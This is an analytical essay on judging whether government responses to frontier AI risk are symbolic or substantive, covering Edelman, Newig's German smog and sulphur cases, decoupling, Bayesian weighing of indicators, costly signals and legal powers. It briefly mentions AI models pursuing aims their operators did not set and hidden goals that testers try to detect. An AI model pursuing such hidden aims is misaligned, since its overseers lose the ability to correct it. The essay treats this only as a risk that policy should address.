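# How to tell symbolic from substantive government responses to AI risk

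## What makes a government response symbolic or substantive

Governments began to respond on a large scale to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in 2023, with declarations, research institutes, funding, agreements with companies and laws. Some of these measures are symbolic, some are substantive, and many are partly both. A symbolic response mainly conveys concern or control and has little effect on the risk it names. A substantive response makes the harm it names less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been. Identifying a substantive response is difficult largely because it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the measure.

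### The risks and the instruments

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The risks it lists include deliberate misuse and loss of control, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Misuse means using a model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or getting past the difficult steps in making a pathogen. Loss of control means that the system pursues aims its operators did not set and cannot readily correct. Governments also worry about accidents, where nobody intends harm but someone has relied on a system for a task it does badly.

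These instruments could affect the risks in different ways. A declaration is not binding and works only if it changes what its signatories or their audiences do. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, and both have since renamed theirs. Much of an institute's work is pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Research funding pays for methods that may help later. Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law enforces, like those that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. Binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, gives a regulator the power to demand information and impose fines. Most of these instruments lower the risk only if they change what developers,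 the companies that train frontier models, do.

Ranking instruments from weak to strong is not enough to determine which responses are symbolic and which are substantive. A legislature can pass a binding law with a threshold so high that no company ever reaches it, and a company can keep a promise that no court could enforce. An assessor can use a measure's form to decide where to look for an effect, but whether the measure has one is a separate question, which political scientists were debating long before frontier AI models existed.

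### Reassurance without protection

The argument goes back to Murray Edelman, an American political scientist who studied the regulation of business. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), Edelman tried to explain why groups with an obvious stake in a policy often stay quiet about it. He distinguished a group's interest in resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, from its interest in symbols that a threat is under control. If a government satisfies only the interest in symbols, the group may go quiet even though the distribution of resources hasn't changed.

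Utility prices are the clearest example. Edelman (1973) wrote in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that if private gas and electricity companies could raise their rates whenever they pleased, any company that did so every year or two would face massive protests. When a state commission permits the same increases, few people object in public. Consumers pay the same bill in both cases, but with a commission they believe somebody is watching the companies. Politicians who support the commission, or promise to strengthen it, win votes for doing so even if it protects nobody.

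Edelman thought policy works symbolically only when the public is anxious and the facts are too ambiguous or complex for ordinary people to check. People in a poor neighbourhood who want a traffic light, by contrast, know whether they have got one, and a farming corporation knows what its subsidy is worth. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. Few voters can judge whether a laboratory's safety test was any good, and the worst outcomes that governments name have no track record that would show a trend.

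Edelman also argued that legal symbols, by reassuring the public, let organised groups claim more tangible resources than they otherwise could (quoted in Econlib's *a must read*, 2010). The AI equivalent would be a developer that meets less resistance to a risky release because a government institute exists, regardless of what the institute does.

The evidence for this account is uneven. Edelman could cite decades of work by economists and political scientists showing that regulators often protected consumers poorly, but the evidence that the regulators' existence kept consumers quiet is mostly that consumers were quiet. The 1960 article concedes that people may also keep silent out of indifference or because they think protest is futile. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on how public attention changes at the moment a government acts, which Edelman did not have.

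### Two scales instead of one

People usually call lawmaking symbolic when they think a law is useless or deceptive, and they easily confuse the two charges. *Symbolische Umweltgesetzgebung* (Newig, 2003) offers the definition most useful to an assessor. It separates the charges by rating each law twice, once for its substantive effect and once for its political usefulness.

The substantive rating shows how far a law could be expected, when the legislature passed it, to achieve its stated purpose. Newig looked at whether the text matches that purpose, whether its measures suit the purpose, whether the authorities can enforce them, and how likely people are to comply. The political rating shows how far the law could be expected to relieve the pressure on politicians to act, win them approval or serve some other strategic purpose. For both ratings, Newig used the law's text and circumstances,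 and interviews with people in politics and the civil service about what they had wanted and expected. A law is symbolic when its substantive rating is low and its political rating is high.

Both ratings are matters of degree, but if each is cut in two they give four combinations:

| | Little political usefulness | Much political usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Large effect on the risk** | Quiet technical work: testers find a flaw, the developer repairs it, no minister announces it | A popular measure that works |
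| **Little effect on the risk** | A dead letter that few people notice or miss | A symbolic response |

The top right cell matters most in practice. A measure can benefit a minister and still be substantive, so critics who consider only the political benefit have assessed it on only one of the scales. The bottom left cell covers measures that fail without reassuring anybody.

Newig also sorted symbolic laws into four types, which apply easily to AI policy. An alibi law lets a government show that it has acted. A compromise law settles a dispute with wording that each side can present as a victory. An appellative law urges good conduct. In the fourth type, the legislature sets the law up to fail in execution, for example by leaving out what enforcement would need. Newig thought symbolic laws could be harmful as well as ineffective, because people may become less willing to take the measures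 that would solve a problem once it appears solved or at least under control.

### Smog and sulphur

*Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (Newig, 2007) tests the definition by comparing two German measures. It uses the Summer Smog Act of 1995 as the model case of a symbolic measure and the Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants of 1983 as the model case of a substantive one.

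Ozone near the ground is the main ingredient of summer smog and can damage the lungs. It forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, both of which vehicles emit. In July 1993 the state of Hesse ordered speed limits of 90 kilometres an hour on motorways and 80 on other roads whenever ozone reached 240 micrograms per cubic metre. According to *Bodennahes Ozon*, a study for Greenpeace by Teufel, Arnold and colleagues (1999), Hesse lowered the trigger to 215 a year later and then declared three ozone alarms in two months during the hot summer of 1994. Researchers in Wuppertal watched the level climb day after day to 260, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *25 Years of Ozone Warnings* (2019).

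The Los Angeles Times (1994) described a national quarrel over whether Germans should slow down on motorways that normally have no speed limit. Polls suggested they were willing. In a 1993 survey, 72% supported a general traffic ban in large cities once ozone passed certain limits, and in another survey in August 1994, 86% favoured speed limits during summer smog. The car industry opposed even temporary limits because it feared they would set a precedent for permanent ones.

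According to Teufel and colleagues, pressure from Hesse's rules led the federal government to draft a national law, which passed in July 1995. The Act provided for driving bans once several monitoring stations had recorded 240 micrograms, but it exempted cars with modern catalytic converters and a long list of journeys, including much commuting and holiday travel. By July 1998, according to their figures, only 4.7 million of Germany's 41.7 million cars had no pollution control, so a ban that summer would still have let most people drive.

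Newig counted newspaper articles about ozone month by month and compared the counts with the ozone record. After the Act passed, coverage collapsed, far more abruptly than attention to environmental problems normally fades. If newspapers had only been losing interest in the topic, the decline should have been gradual. Edelman lacked this evidence. Article counts are a rough measure of public concern, but the main national newspapers all showed the same pattern.

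From about nine million readings in south-western Germany, Teufel and colleagues calculated that the long-term average ozone level was still rising in the late 1990s. Extreme peaks did eventually become rare. When asked how things had changed since 1994, scientists at Forschungszentrum Jülich pointed to catalytic converters, which Germany had introduced well before 1995. An assessor who saw only the Act and the later fall in peaks would credit the Act with the fall. The Act may deserve a little credit, since exempting cleaner cars gives owners of dirty ones a reason to replace them, but the fleet was changing anyway.

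A stronger law might have worked. At a parliamentary hearing in June 1995, a meteorologist testified that the drop in traffic at weekends had no significant effect on ozone, which would make speed limits pointless. Teufel and colleagues checked this against data from all German stations for 1990 to 1995. Average ozone hardly varied over the week, but the stations together logged 195 hours above 220 micrograms on Mondays and 1,252 on Saturdays, after five days of heavy traffic. Greenpeace, which wanted a stricter law, paid for the analysis, but the difference is large. It suggests that peaks build up over days, and that a ban starting only at 240 micrograms therefore starts late.

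The 1983 Ordinance dealt with sulphur dioxide from power stations and other large furnaces, which many Germans blamed for the dying of their forests. Officials had worked on drafts since 1977, but the matter moved quickly only when the forests became a national preoccupation in the early 1980s, so the Ordinance was politically useful. It also set emission limits that forced operators of existing coal plants to install desulphurisation equipment or close. Germany's sulphur dioxide emissions fell from about 7.5 million tonnes in 1980 to 2.9 million in 1993, according to *Explanation of Key Trends* from the federal environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. That fall overstates the Ordinance's effect because the figures include East Germany, where much heavy industry shut down after 1990. Still, the Ordinance led plants to install equipment that directly removed sulphur dioxide from their flue gas,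 while the Smog Act had no such direct physical link to cleaner air.

Public attention is a poor guide to the size of a risk. Newig and Hesselmann (2004), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Public Attention towards Environmental Issues*, observed that concern seldom peaks when conditions are worst and more often rises once they have begun to improve. An assessor therefore needs to track both attention and harm. If attention falls while the harm continues, that suggests the response was symbolic. If both fall, the assessor still has to ask why the harm fell.

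Newig picked two cases for their contrast, so they cannot show how common symbolic laws are, but they do suggest where to expect them. Some of the hypotheses Newig examined were that symbolic laws are more likely when the costs of regulation exceed its benefits, when the problem is complex, and when a law must govern a large and mixed population. Millions of motorists, for example, are harder to regulate than the operators of large boilers. Developers of frontier models resemble the boiler operators in this respect, since there are few of them and governments can easily locate them, while the people who might misuse a model are more like the motorists.

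### Where a policy comes apart

The Smog Act shows a policy failing to reach its object, but the connection between the two can break in more than one place. Organisational sociologists call such a break decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in a 1977 article on why schools, hospitals and firms have such similar formal structures. They argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy, and with it money and support. The procedures often get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep them on paper, do the work differently in practice and discourage close inspection, which would expose the difference.

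In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell named this policy–practice decoupling and described a second form, means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy, sometimes diligently, but the activity has little to do with the intended result. They thought this second form was spreading, partly because outside monitors had become better at checking compliance. An organisation that must prove it follows its procedures will follow them, and will hire people to document that it does, whether or not the procedures achieve anything.

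A government might announce that its institute will test every frontier model before release. If developers never hand over the models, there is a gap between policy and practice, and anyone who can see the access records will find it. A second gap appears if the institute tests every model skillfully and on time, but nobody acts on the findings and developers release the models unchanged. The institute's annual report will still look excellent, so finding this gap requires tracing what followed from each test, which takes longer. Germany's Smog Act would have had this second gap even if the police had enforced every driving ban.

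### Intent, effort and results

Researchers who study corporate climate pledges also have to tell symbolic action from substantive action, but they have better data because companies must often publish their emissions. *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a systematic review of environmental management articles, found that scholars use three different tests: intent (a firm's motives for acting), effort (how deeply it has changed its operations), and results (whether its environmental performance has improved).

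Studies often combine these tests. Hudson's *Symbolic responses* repeats a definition from a 2015 paper by Penna and Geels, in which substantive action consists of definite moves that attempt to change the situation and often requires money, equipment and staff. This definition tests for intent and effort, but hardly for whether the situation changed. Penna and Geels also pointed out that a firm may develop a new technology for show, or to demonstrate that a proposed rule is unworkable. The firm is then spending real money to prevent the remedy.

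Judging a single measure by intent, effort and results can lead to opposite conclusions. A minister might found a testing institute mainly to have something to announce at a summit, which makes the response symbolic by intent. If the institute then hires a hundred specialists and buys computing time, the response is substantive by effort. Its testers might find a way to extract instructions for a weapon from a new model. If the developer closes the gap before release, the response is substantive by results too. If the developer ignores the finding, the response is symbolic by results, but the minister's motives didn't cause that outcome.

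Good intentions can also make an ineffective law look less symbolic. Newig's third case was a German waste act of 1994, which legislators sincerely believed would help with the country's mounting rubbish. In substance it was almost as ineffective as the Smog Act, but Newig counted it as less symbolic because the definition gives weight to what legislators intended.

There are good reasons to depart from Newig here and judge responses by their effect. A person harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack is no better off because the government meant well. Intent is also hard to establish, since a cabinet or parliament contains many people with different motives. Even sincerity does little to distinguish substantive responses from symbolic ones, because, as Edelman remarked, the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them. Effort is easier to observe, but in means–ends decoupling,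 governments make an effort that has no effect. Judging by effect also means that calling a response "symbolic" does not accuse anyone of bad faith, since the term also covers honest failures that mainly reassure people.

The drawback of this choice is that effects come last, and for rare catastrophes they may never be directly visible. For example, nobody can count the engineered pandemics that a policy prevented. An early verdict is therefore a forecast, and intent and effort are evidence for it. Officials who do not want a rule to work tend to leave signs, such as a late exemption or a missing budget line, and an assessor can use these to identify where the rule will probably fail. Actions that are hard to take or reverse are better evidence of intentions than speeches are. But if a well-measured effect contradicts a forecast based on motives, the assessor should go by the effect.

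### The objection that every policy is symbolic

Some scholars think the contrast is misguided. Boussaguet and Faucher complained in their review *Beyond a "gesture"* (2020) that other political scientists treat the symbolic side of policy as "mere communication" and less real than the rest. In *Symbolic Policy* (2024), they argued that every policy has a symbolic dimension, because every policy conveys something to citizens about what the problem is, who belongs to the community and who is in charge.

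Boussaguet and Faucher open with the French president's proposal, days after the Paris attacks of November 2015, for a constitutional power to strip convicted terrorists of French citizenship if they held a second nationality. The law already allowed this, and the Council of State saw limited practical relevance in the proposal. Critics called it symbolic, meaning empty. Boussaguet and Faucher think it had a good deal of content, because it was a concession to the opposition when political unity was wavering and signalled to the population who belonged to the nation.

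They also charge Edelman with cynicism, for portraying leaders who knowingly manipulate the public. This is too strong a charge against the 1973 paper, which states that misleading symbols need not be deliberate deceptions, but it is fairer as a criticism of how later writers used Edelman. In *Symbolic environmental politics*, Barry and Blühdorn make a similar complaint about environmental debate, where activists long divided the world into a dishonest elite and a public that wanted real change. They argue that many educated citizens care about the environment but are equally attached to habits that damage it, and that symbolic action helps them live with the contradiction. Newig likewise read the Smog Act as a sign that citizens were ready to let themselves be deceived. The polls don't fit that reading well, because large majorities had asked for stricter measures than they got, although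 supporting a speed limit in a telephone poll requires no sacrifice.

The more basic complaint, that the symbolic and the material are not opposites, is correct, and it is a strong objection to any scheme that puts them at two ends of one scale. Boussaguet and Faucher cite a study by Amy Mazur that ranked French policies on equality at work from "highly symbolic" to "material". On such a scale, a measure can become more substantive only by becoming less symbolic, so there is no proper place for the 1983 Ordinance, which responded to a national fear and also cleaned the flue gas. Two separate scales solve this problem, because a reader can accept that every measure has some political meaning, and that the French citizenship proposal had a great deal, and still ask separately what the proposal did about terrorism.

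The two-scale definition also allows for symbols to have practical effects. A declaration may change what officials and companies consider acceptable. If a declaration leads a developer to hold back a dangerous model, the risk has fallen, and that should count on the substantive scale.

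## Choosing indicators before looking at the evidence

After a year, an AI safety institute can usually list its meetings, papers and tests. Someone who reads that list before deciding what counts as success will probably count whatever is on it. It is safer to write down beforehand how the initiative should lower the risk, what evidence it should produce if it does, and when that evidence should appear.

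### Writing down the causal chain

The causal chain has four parts: the risk, the people who must act differently, their reason for doing so, and the way their new behaviour makes the harm less likely or less severe. The reason is the easiest part to leave out, because a plan can read perfectly well without it. Here are outline chains for a testing scheme, a grant programme and a declaration:

| | Pre-deployment testing | Research grant programme | Summit declaration |
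|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | A model helps a novice make a pathogen | A model pursues aims its operators did not set, and nobody notices | Developers release models too early because they expect rivals to |
| **Who must act differently** | The developer, after testers report the problem | Researchers, then developers | Governments that sign, then developers |
| **Why they would** | Fear of a regulator, a lawsuit or bad publicity | Researchers want the money; developers want a cheap method that works | Each expects the others to keep to the text |
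| **How that lowers the risk** | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release keep the help out of reach | Developers catch the problem before it does harm | Developers take more time over safety |
| **Link most likely to fail** | From the finding to the release decision | From a published method to its use on frontier models | From the signature to any specific duty |

Findings from pre-deployment testing are only weakly linked to the release decision wherever the developer makes that decision alone. Developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model proves dangerous, but they can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later versions of these frameworks, records one developer that had promised not to release a model externally if its risk was "high". The later version allows release once mitigations have brought the risk down to moderate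 or lower. The developer disclosed the change, and effective mitigations would protect people as much as withholding the model would. But a government tester who reports a high risk can no longer expect that finding alone to stop the release.

A threshold can also be too lax to catch much. An earlier framework from the developer xAI accepted a model for deployment if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of models' honesty. A model that lied in 40% of cases would have met that threshold.

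*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a release gate, where regulators would eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, more mitigations or further training.

The managers of a grant programme control only the first steps towards its intended effect. They can pay people to study how to detect hidden aims in a model, and the researchers may succeed, but a developer still has to run the method on its own frontier models, which takes computing time and may delay a release. If the grants go to people who would have done the same work anyway, the programme doesn't even add to the research.

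A declaration may address a real problem. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats beneficial AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices. A declaration could therefore help if it convinced each company that the others would also slow down. But if the text gives nobody a specific duty, an assessor cannot check anyone's behaviour against it until something further, such as a law or a company's dated promise, creates one.

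### The evidence grid

The same five questions suit all of these chains. Together they make up the evidence grid:

| Question | What to look for | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| **What powers does the initiative have?** | A legal right to demand access or information; a penalty for refusing; a case in which officials used either | Rights and penalties within a year; first use within three years |
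| **What resources does it have?** | Funding fixed for several years; technical staff in post; enough computing power | Within a year |
| **What did it deliver?** | Tests finished before the models' release; methods or rules that outsiders can inspect | Within 18 months |
| **What did developers change?** | A safeguard repaired after a finding; a delayed release; a stricter safety framework | Repairs and delays within weeks of a test; wider changes within two years |
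| **Did the risk fall?** | Safeguards that take testers longer to break; fewer or milder incidents than with comparable models outside the initiative | Two to five years, and for rare catastrophes perhaps never |

Powers and resources are inputs, which a government puts into an initiative. Tests, reports and rules are outputs, which the initiative produces. Changes in developers' behaviour and in the risk are outcomes, which matter most but are the hardest to observe.

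The dates are rules of thumb, counted from the announcement, and a research programme should get longer than a testing team. They need to be fixed early because, without a date, a defender can always reply that the results are still to come, and a critic can declare failure after six months. The questions also need adapting to the chain. A grant programme shouldn't be marked down for having no power over developers, because it doesn't need any. But a testing institute with no right of access depends on developers' goodwill.

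The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* distinguishes evidence that evaluators "need to find" from evidence they would "love to find". Need-to-find evidence should almost certainly exist if a theory is right, so its absence counts heavily against the theory. Love-to-find evidence is hard to explain unless the theory is right, so finding it strongly supports the theory, but its absence means little.

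The Bank's evaluators used this distinction to judge whether the Bank's ideas had shaped one country's reforms. They needed to find some overlap between the two, and would have loved to find distinctive wording from a Bank report in the reform document, provided nobody else had proposed anything similar. For a testing institute, access to models before release is need-to-find evidence, while a developer fixing a flaw that only the institute had reported would be love-to-find evidence.

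Document dates can help settle who influenced whom. The evaluators first saw signs that a domestic think tank might have shaped the reforms more than the Bank had, so they compared documents chronologically. Many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's older papers and appeared in early drafts of the Bank's report before they appeared in the think tank's own report. Part of the case is circumstantial because the evaluators never managed to interview the national officials, and the Bank was assessing its own influence. The method is still worth using. If a developer adds a safeguard after a government test, its earlier documents may show whether it had already planned it.

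Finding no evidence counts against an initiative only if the assessor would probably have seen evidence had there been any. For example, testers who work under confidentiality agreements may have changed a release without leaving any public trace.

### How much an indicator is worth

An indicator supports the view that an initiative is substantive only if it is likelier to appear under a substantive initiative than under a symbolic one. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

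likelihood ratio = probability of the indicator if the initiative is substantive ÷ probability of the indicator if it is symbolic

A ratio of 1 leaves the assessor's opinion where it was. A higher ratio favours the substantive reading, and a ratio below 1 favours the symbolic one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

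A signal that is easy to send can be informative at first and become uninformative once almost everyone sends it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes an online platform that let workers mark themselves as available for more than 30 hours a week. At first, workers who did so were more likely to sign contracts. Later, researchers found that 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available regardless of how busy they were, and that these workers accepted invitations only slightly more often than those who claimed limited availability. Launch events for AI initiatives can become uninformative in the same way, because once every government holds one, a launch no longer distinguishes governments that intend to act from those that don't.

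Suppose a government founds a testing institute, and an assessor has no idea beforehand whether it is substantive or symbolic, so the odds are 1 to 1. This example uses invented numbers and treats substantive and symbolic as the only possibilities, although real initiatives differ by degree.

| Indicator | Probability if substantive | Probability if symbolic | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
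| Launch event with a minister | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Protected funding for several years | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Use of a legal power against an unwilling company | 25% | 5% | 5 | 10 to 1 |

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. The launch doesn't change the odds, however impressive it was, because a symbolic institute would have held one too. The use of the legal power changes the odds most because, although only one in four substantive institutes would ever use one, a far smaller share of symbolic institutes would.

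The same figures can be used to weigh missing evidence. If the institute has never used its power, the odds that it is substantive are multiplied by 75% divided by 95%, or about 0.8, which lowers them only slightly. For access to models before release, absence is stronger evidence than presence. If 95% of substantive institutes and 50% of symbolic ones would have access, finding it less than doubles the odds, but establishing that the institute has no access divides them by ten.

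The answer depends heavily on the assessor's starting odds. On the same evidence, a sceptic who starts at 1 to 4 ends at 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. There are also too few AI safety institutes to estimate the ratios from past cases, so careful people may disagree about them. The World Bank recommends that final reports use "probably" or "very probably" instead of such numbers, unless evaluators can meaningfully quantify the likelihoods. The arithmetic is still useful as a working note, because filling in the column for symbolic initiatives makes the assessor think about how often a symbolic initiative would have produced the same evidence.

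### Evidence with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the indicators are independent within each kind of initiative. Suppose the assessor also learns that the institute has hired eighty engineers and rented a large computing cluster. Each fact might justify a ratio of 2 on its own, and multiplying both by the funding's ratio of 2 would give 8. But the protected funding paid for the engineers and the cluster, and almost any institute with that budget would have spent it on something similar.

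The assessor should instead ask how much more likely a well-funded substantive institute is to hire the engineers than a well-funded symbolic one. If 90% of the substantive institutes would hire them and 75% of the symbolic ones would, the ratio is 1.2. Funding and engineers together then multiply the odds that the institute is substantive by 2.4. Treating the two as independent would multiply those odds by 4.

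Testimony has the same problem. Two colleagues may give the World Bank's evaluators matching accounts of an event because both saw it, or because they agreed on their answers. Ten newspaper articles about an institute's success may all be based on one press release. The remedy is to trace each indicator back to the decision or person behind it, and to give full weight to only one indicator from each origin. Indicators that answer different questions in the grid usually depend less on each other than those that answer the same one, because a budget, for example, does not by itself make a developer change anything.

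### Signals that cost something

Protected funding is stronger evidence of a substantive response than a launch event, partly because it is more expensive. It is an example of a costly signal, an act that requires sacrifice to take or reverse, so a government that didn't mean it would be less inclined to take it. Scholars of international relations have developed this idea at length because governments often need to know whether other governments mean their threats and promises.

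The political scientist Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted these signals by when the sender pays and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the resulting four mechanisms to AI:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI examples from CSET |
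|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models |
| **Sunk costs** | At once | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
| **Installment costs** | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
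| **Reducible costs** | At once | Yes: the sender can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, commitments to help develop AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. Quek compares them to packing one's bags before threatening to move out, since packing takes effort now and saves effort later only for someone who leaves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Extra hospital beds would have made a war less harmful to the Americans, though they would not have won a battle. The report reached Khrushchev shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Buying specialised testing equipment is a similar step for an AI safety institute, because the equipment is useful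 only if the institute goes on to run tests.

Most measures combine several mechanisms. In Quek's example of a foreign military base, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. At a testing institute, the laboratory is a sunk cost and the future payroll is an installment cost. A minister's promise to test every frontier model also ties the government's hands, but only if someone would punish the minister for breaking it.

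Some of CSET's examples fit their mechanisms only under certain conditions. A vote in a multilateral body does not tie a government's hands if the text is too vague for any later act to clearly violate it. Licensing rules may cost companies more than they cost the government sending the signal, so an assessor should check who pays.

### Quek's experiments

Quek also tested whether people believe such signals. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults took part online. They read about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute, one of which threatened war unless the other withdrew. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and to a signal cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

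| Mechanism | Free signal (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one. Its average rating was slightly lower in all three cases, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Quek sees this as support for a conjecture by James Fearon, who developed much of the theory, that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a larger one. With reducible costs, however, credibility rose clearly with each increase in cost.

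In the published version, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high, but this overstates the evidence for installment costs. The high-cost installment signal did not differ significantly from the free one (p = 0.147), and its advantage over the low-cost one was barely significant (p = 0.040). Quek suggests that people discount future payments, which seems reasonable, since a government can promise ten years of funding and stop after two.

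The rows are hard to compare. A free signal is the same under all four mechanisms, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenarios probably affected the answers. Reducible costs may look unusually effective partly because the free signal in that row was rated so low. The scenarios also described imaginary countries with exact, published costs, so the results may not carry over to a real ministry's budget. With those reservations, the results suggest that spending a token sum on AI safety may make a government no more credible than a speech would.

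### From belief to intent, and from intent to effect

Quek measured people's beliefs, which can be mistaken. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the higher-effort promises more often, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. If citizens respond to public spending in the same way, an expensive institute could reassure them even if its cost reveals nothing about the government.

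A costly signal can reveal the sender's intentions when the sender chose to send it. Lang and colleagues (2023) ran four studies with 1,440 Americans, in which groups competed and each member could contribute to a common pool. Costly signals identified the more cooperative people when participants chose whether to send them, but not when the researchers assigned people to send them. The signals reflected an existing intention to cooperate rather than creating one. By the same reasoning, publishing unwelcome test results reveals more about an institute's leaders when they choose to do it than when a statute requires it, though the statute may still do more for safety.

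Even a voluntary action is uninformative if an insincere government would have done the same. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs are a poor way to do this, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, and so would incur them too. The problem is milder in domestic politics, but a government that mainly wants to calm voters may still find a large institute worth the money.

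Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, such as a deposit that the United States would get back if it kept its commitment and lose if it broke it. But they doubt that any deposit could outweigh the gains from overwhelming power. They also point out that intentions can change when leaders do, so a signal that was reliable under one government may be misleading under the next.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional, that noise can confuse their audience, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. For example, an institute may withhold a test result because it describes a dangerous ability, and outsiders may mistake the silence for inactivity.

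Even a perfectly reliable signal of intent would not show whether the programme works. The German waste act of 1994 had sincere supporters but little effect, and a government can spend heavily for ten years on research that no developer uses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of sincere initiatives and 10% of insincere ones lower the risk, and that the assessor puts the probability of sincerity at 50%. The chance that the initiative lowers the risk is then 25%. A very costly signal that raises the probability of sincerity to 90% raises that chance to 37%, and certainty that the government is sincere would raise it only to 40%.

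To get beyond 40%, the assessor needs evidence about the later links in the causal chain. The use of a legal power against an unwilling developer provides some of that evidence, which is partly why it deserves its high ratio. It shows that the government was willing to accept a conflict, and it also pressures the developer to do something it had refused to do.

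## Checking legal powers, scope and secrecy

An assessor can usually check an initiative's powers on the day a government announces it, because the text is public. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) assesses such texts by their obligation, precision and delegation. These measures were designed for international agreements but also suit domestic orders and statutes.

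### What to look for in the text

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds someone. The treaty article that makes a diplomatic mission's archives inviolable, without conditions, is about as binding as international law gets. Other duties have escape clauses or require only an effort, as when members of the International Monetary Fund promise to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Texts such as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 are at the weak end, because their signatories make clear that they don't intend to be legally bound.

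Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is precise, while a ban on reckless driving leaves someone to judge later what counts as reckless. The least precise rules are so vague that nobody can determine whether a party has complied.

Delegation is the authority the parties give to someone else to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. It matters most when the wording is vague. American antitrust law forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade without listing them all, and this works because courts and agencies decide what counts as one. Where no such body exists, the people the rule governs interpret it themselves.

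The three measures are matters of degree and can vary independently. None of them measures how strict a rule is. For example, drivers who normally do 50 may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. The measures also don't show whether a rule works. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that it could be used to study whether legal rules increase compliance.

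They also did not require coercive enforcement, which international law seldom has. An assessor of AI policy should check for it separately, since developers often have commercial reasons to refuse a government's request. The assessor should also check which models and dangers a rule covers, because even a strict rule does nothing about the rest.

| Measure | Question for the assessor | Strong sign | Weak sign |
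|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligation** | Who must do what? | Developers "shall" give access | Developers "may" give access |
| **Precision** | Could an outsider tell whether someone had complied? | A published threshold and a deadline | Undefined terms |
| **Delegation** | Who decides disputed cases? | A court or independent regulator bound by rules | The parties themselves |
| **Coverage** | Which models and risks are in scope? | Every model able to cause the harm | Exemptions for some of them |
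| **Consequences** | What happens after a refusal? | A fine or a halt to release | Nothing |

These assessments can change. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly vague. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise rules, and afterwards a procedure for dealing with countries that broke them. Stronger rules may therefore follow a weak first text, but an assessor should give it credit for them only once they exist.

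### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

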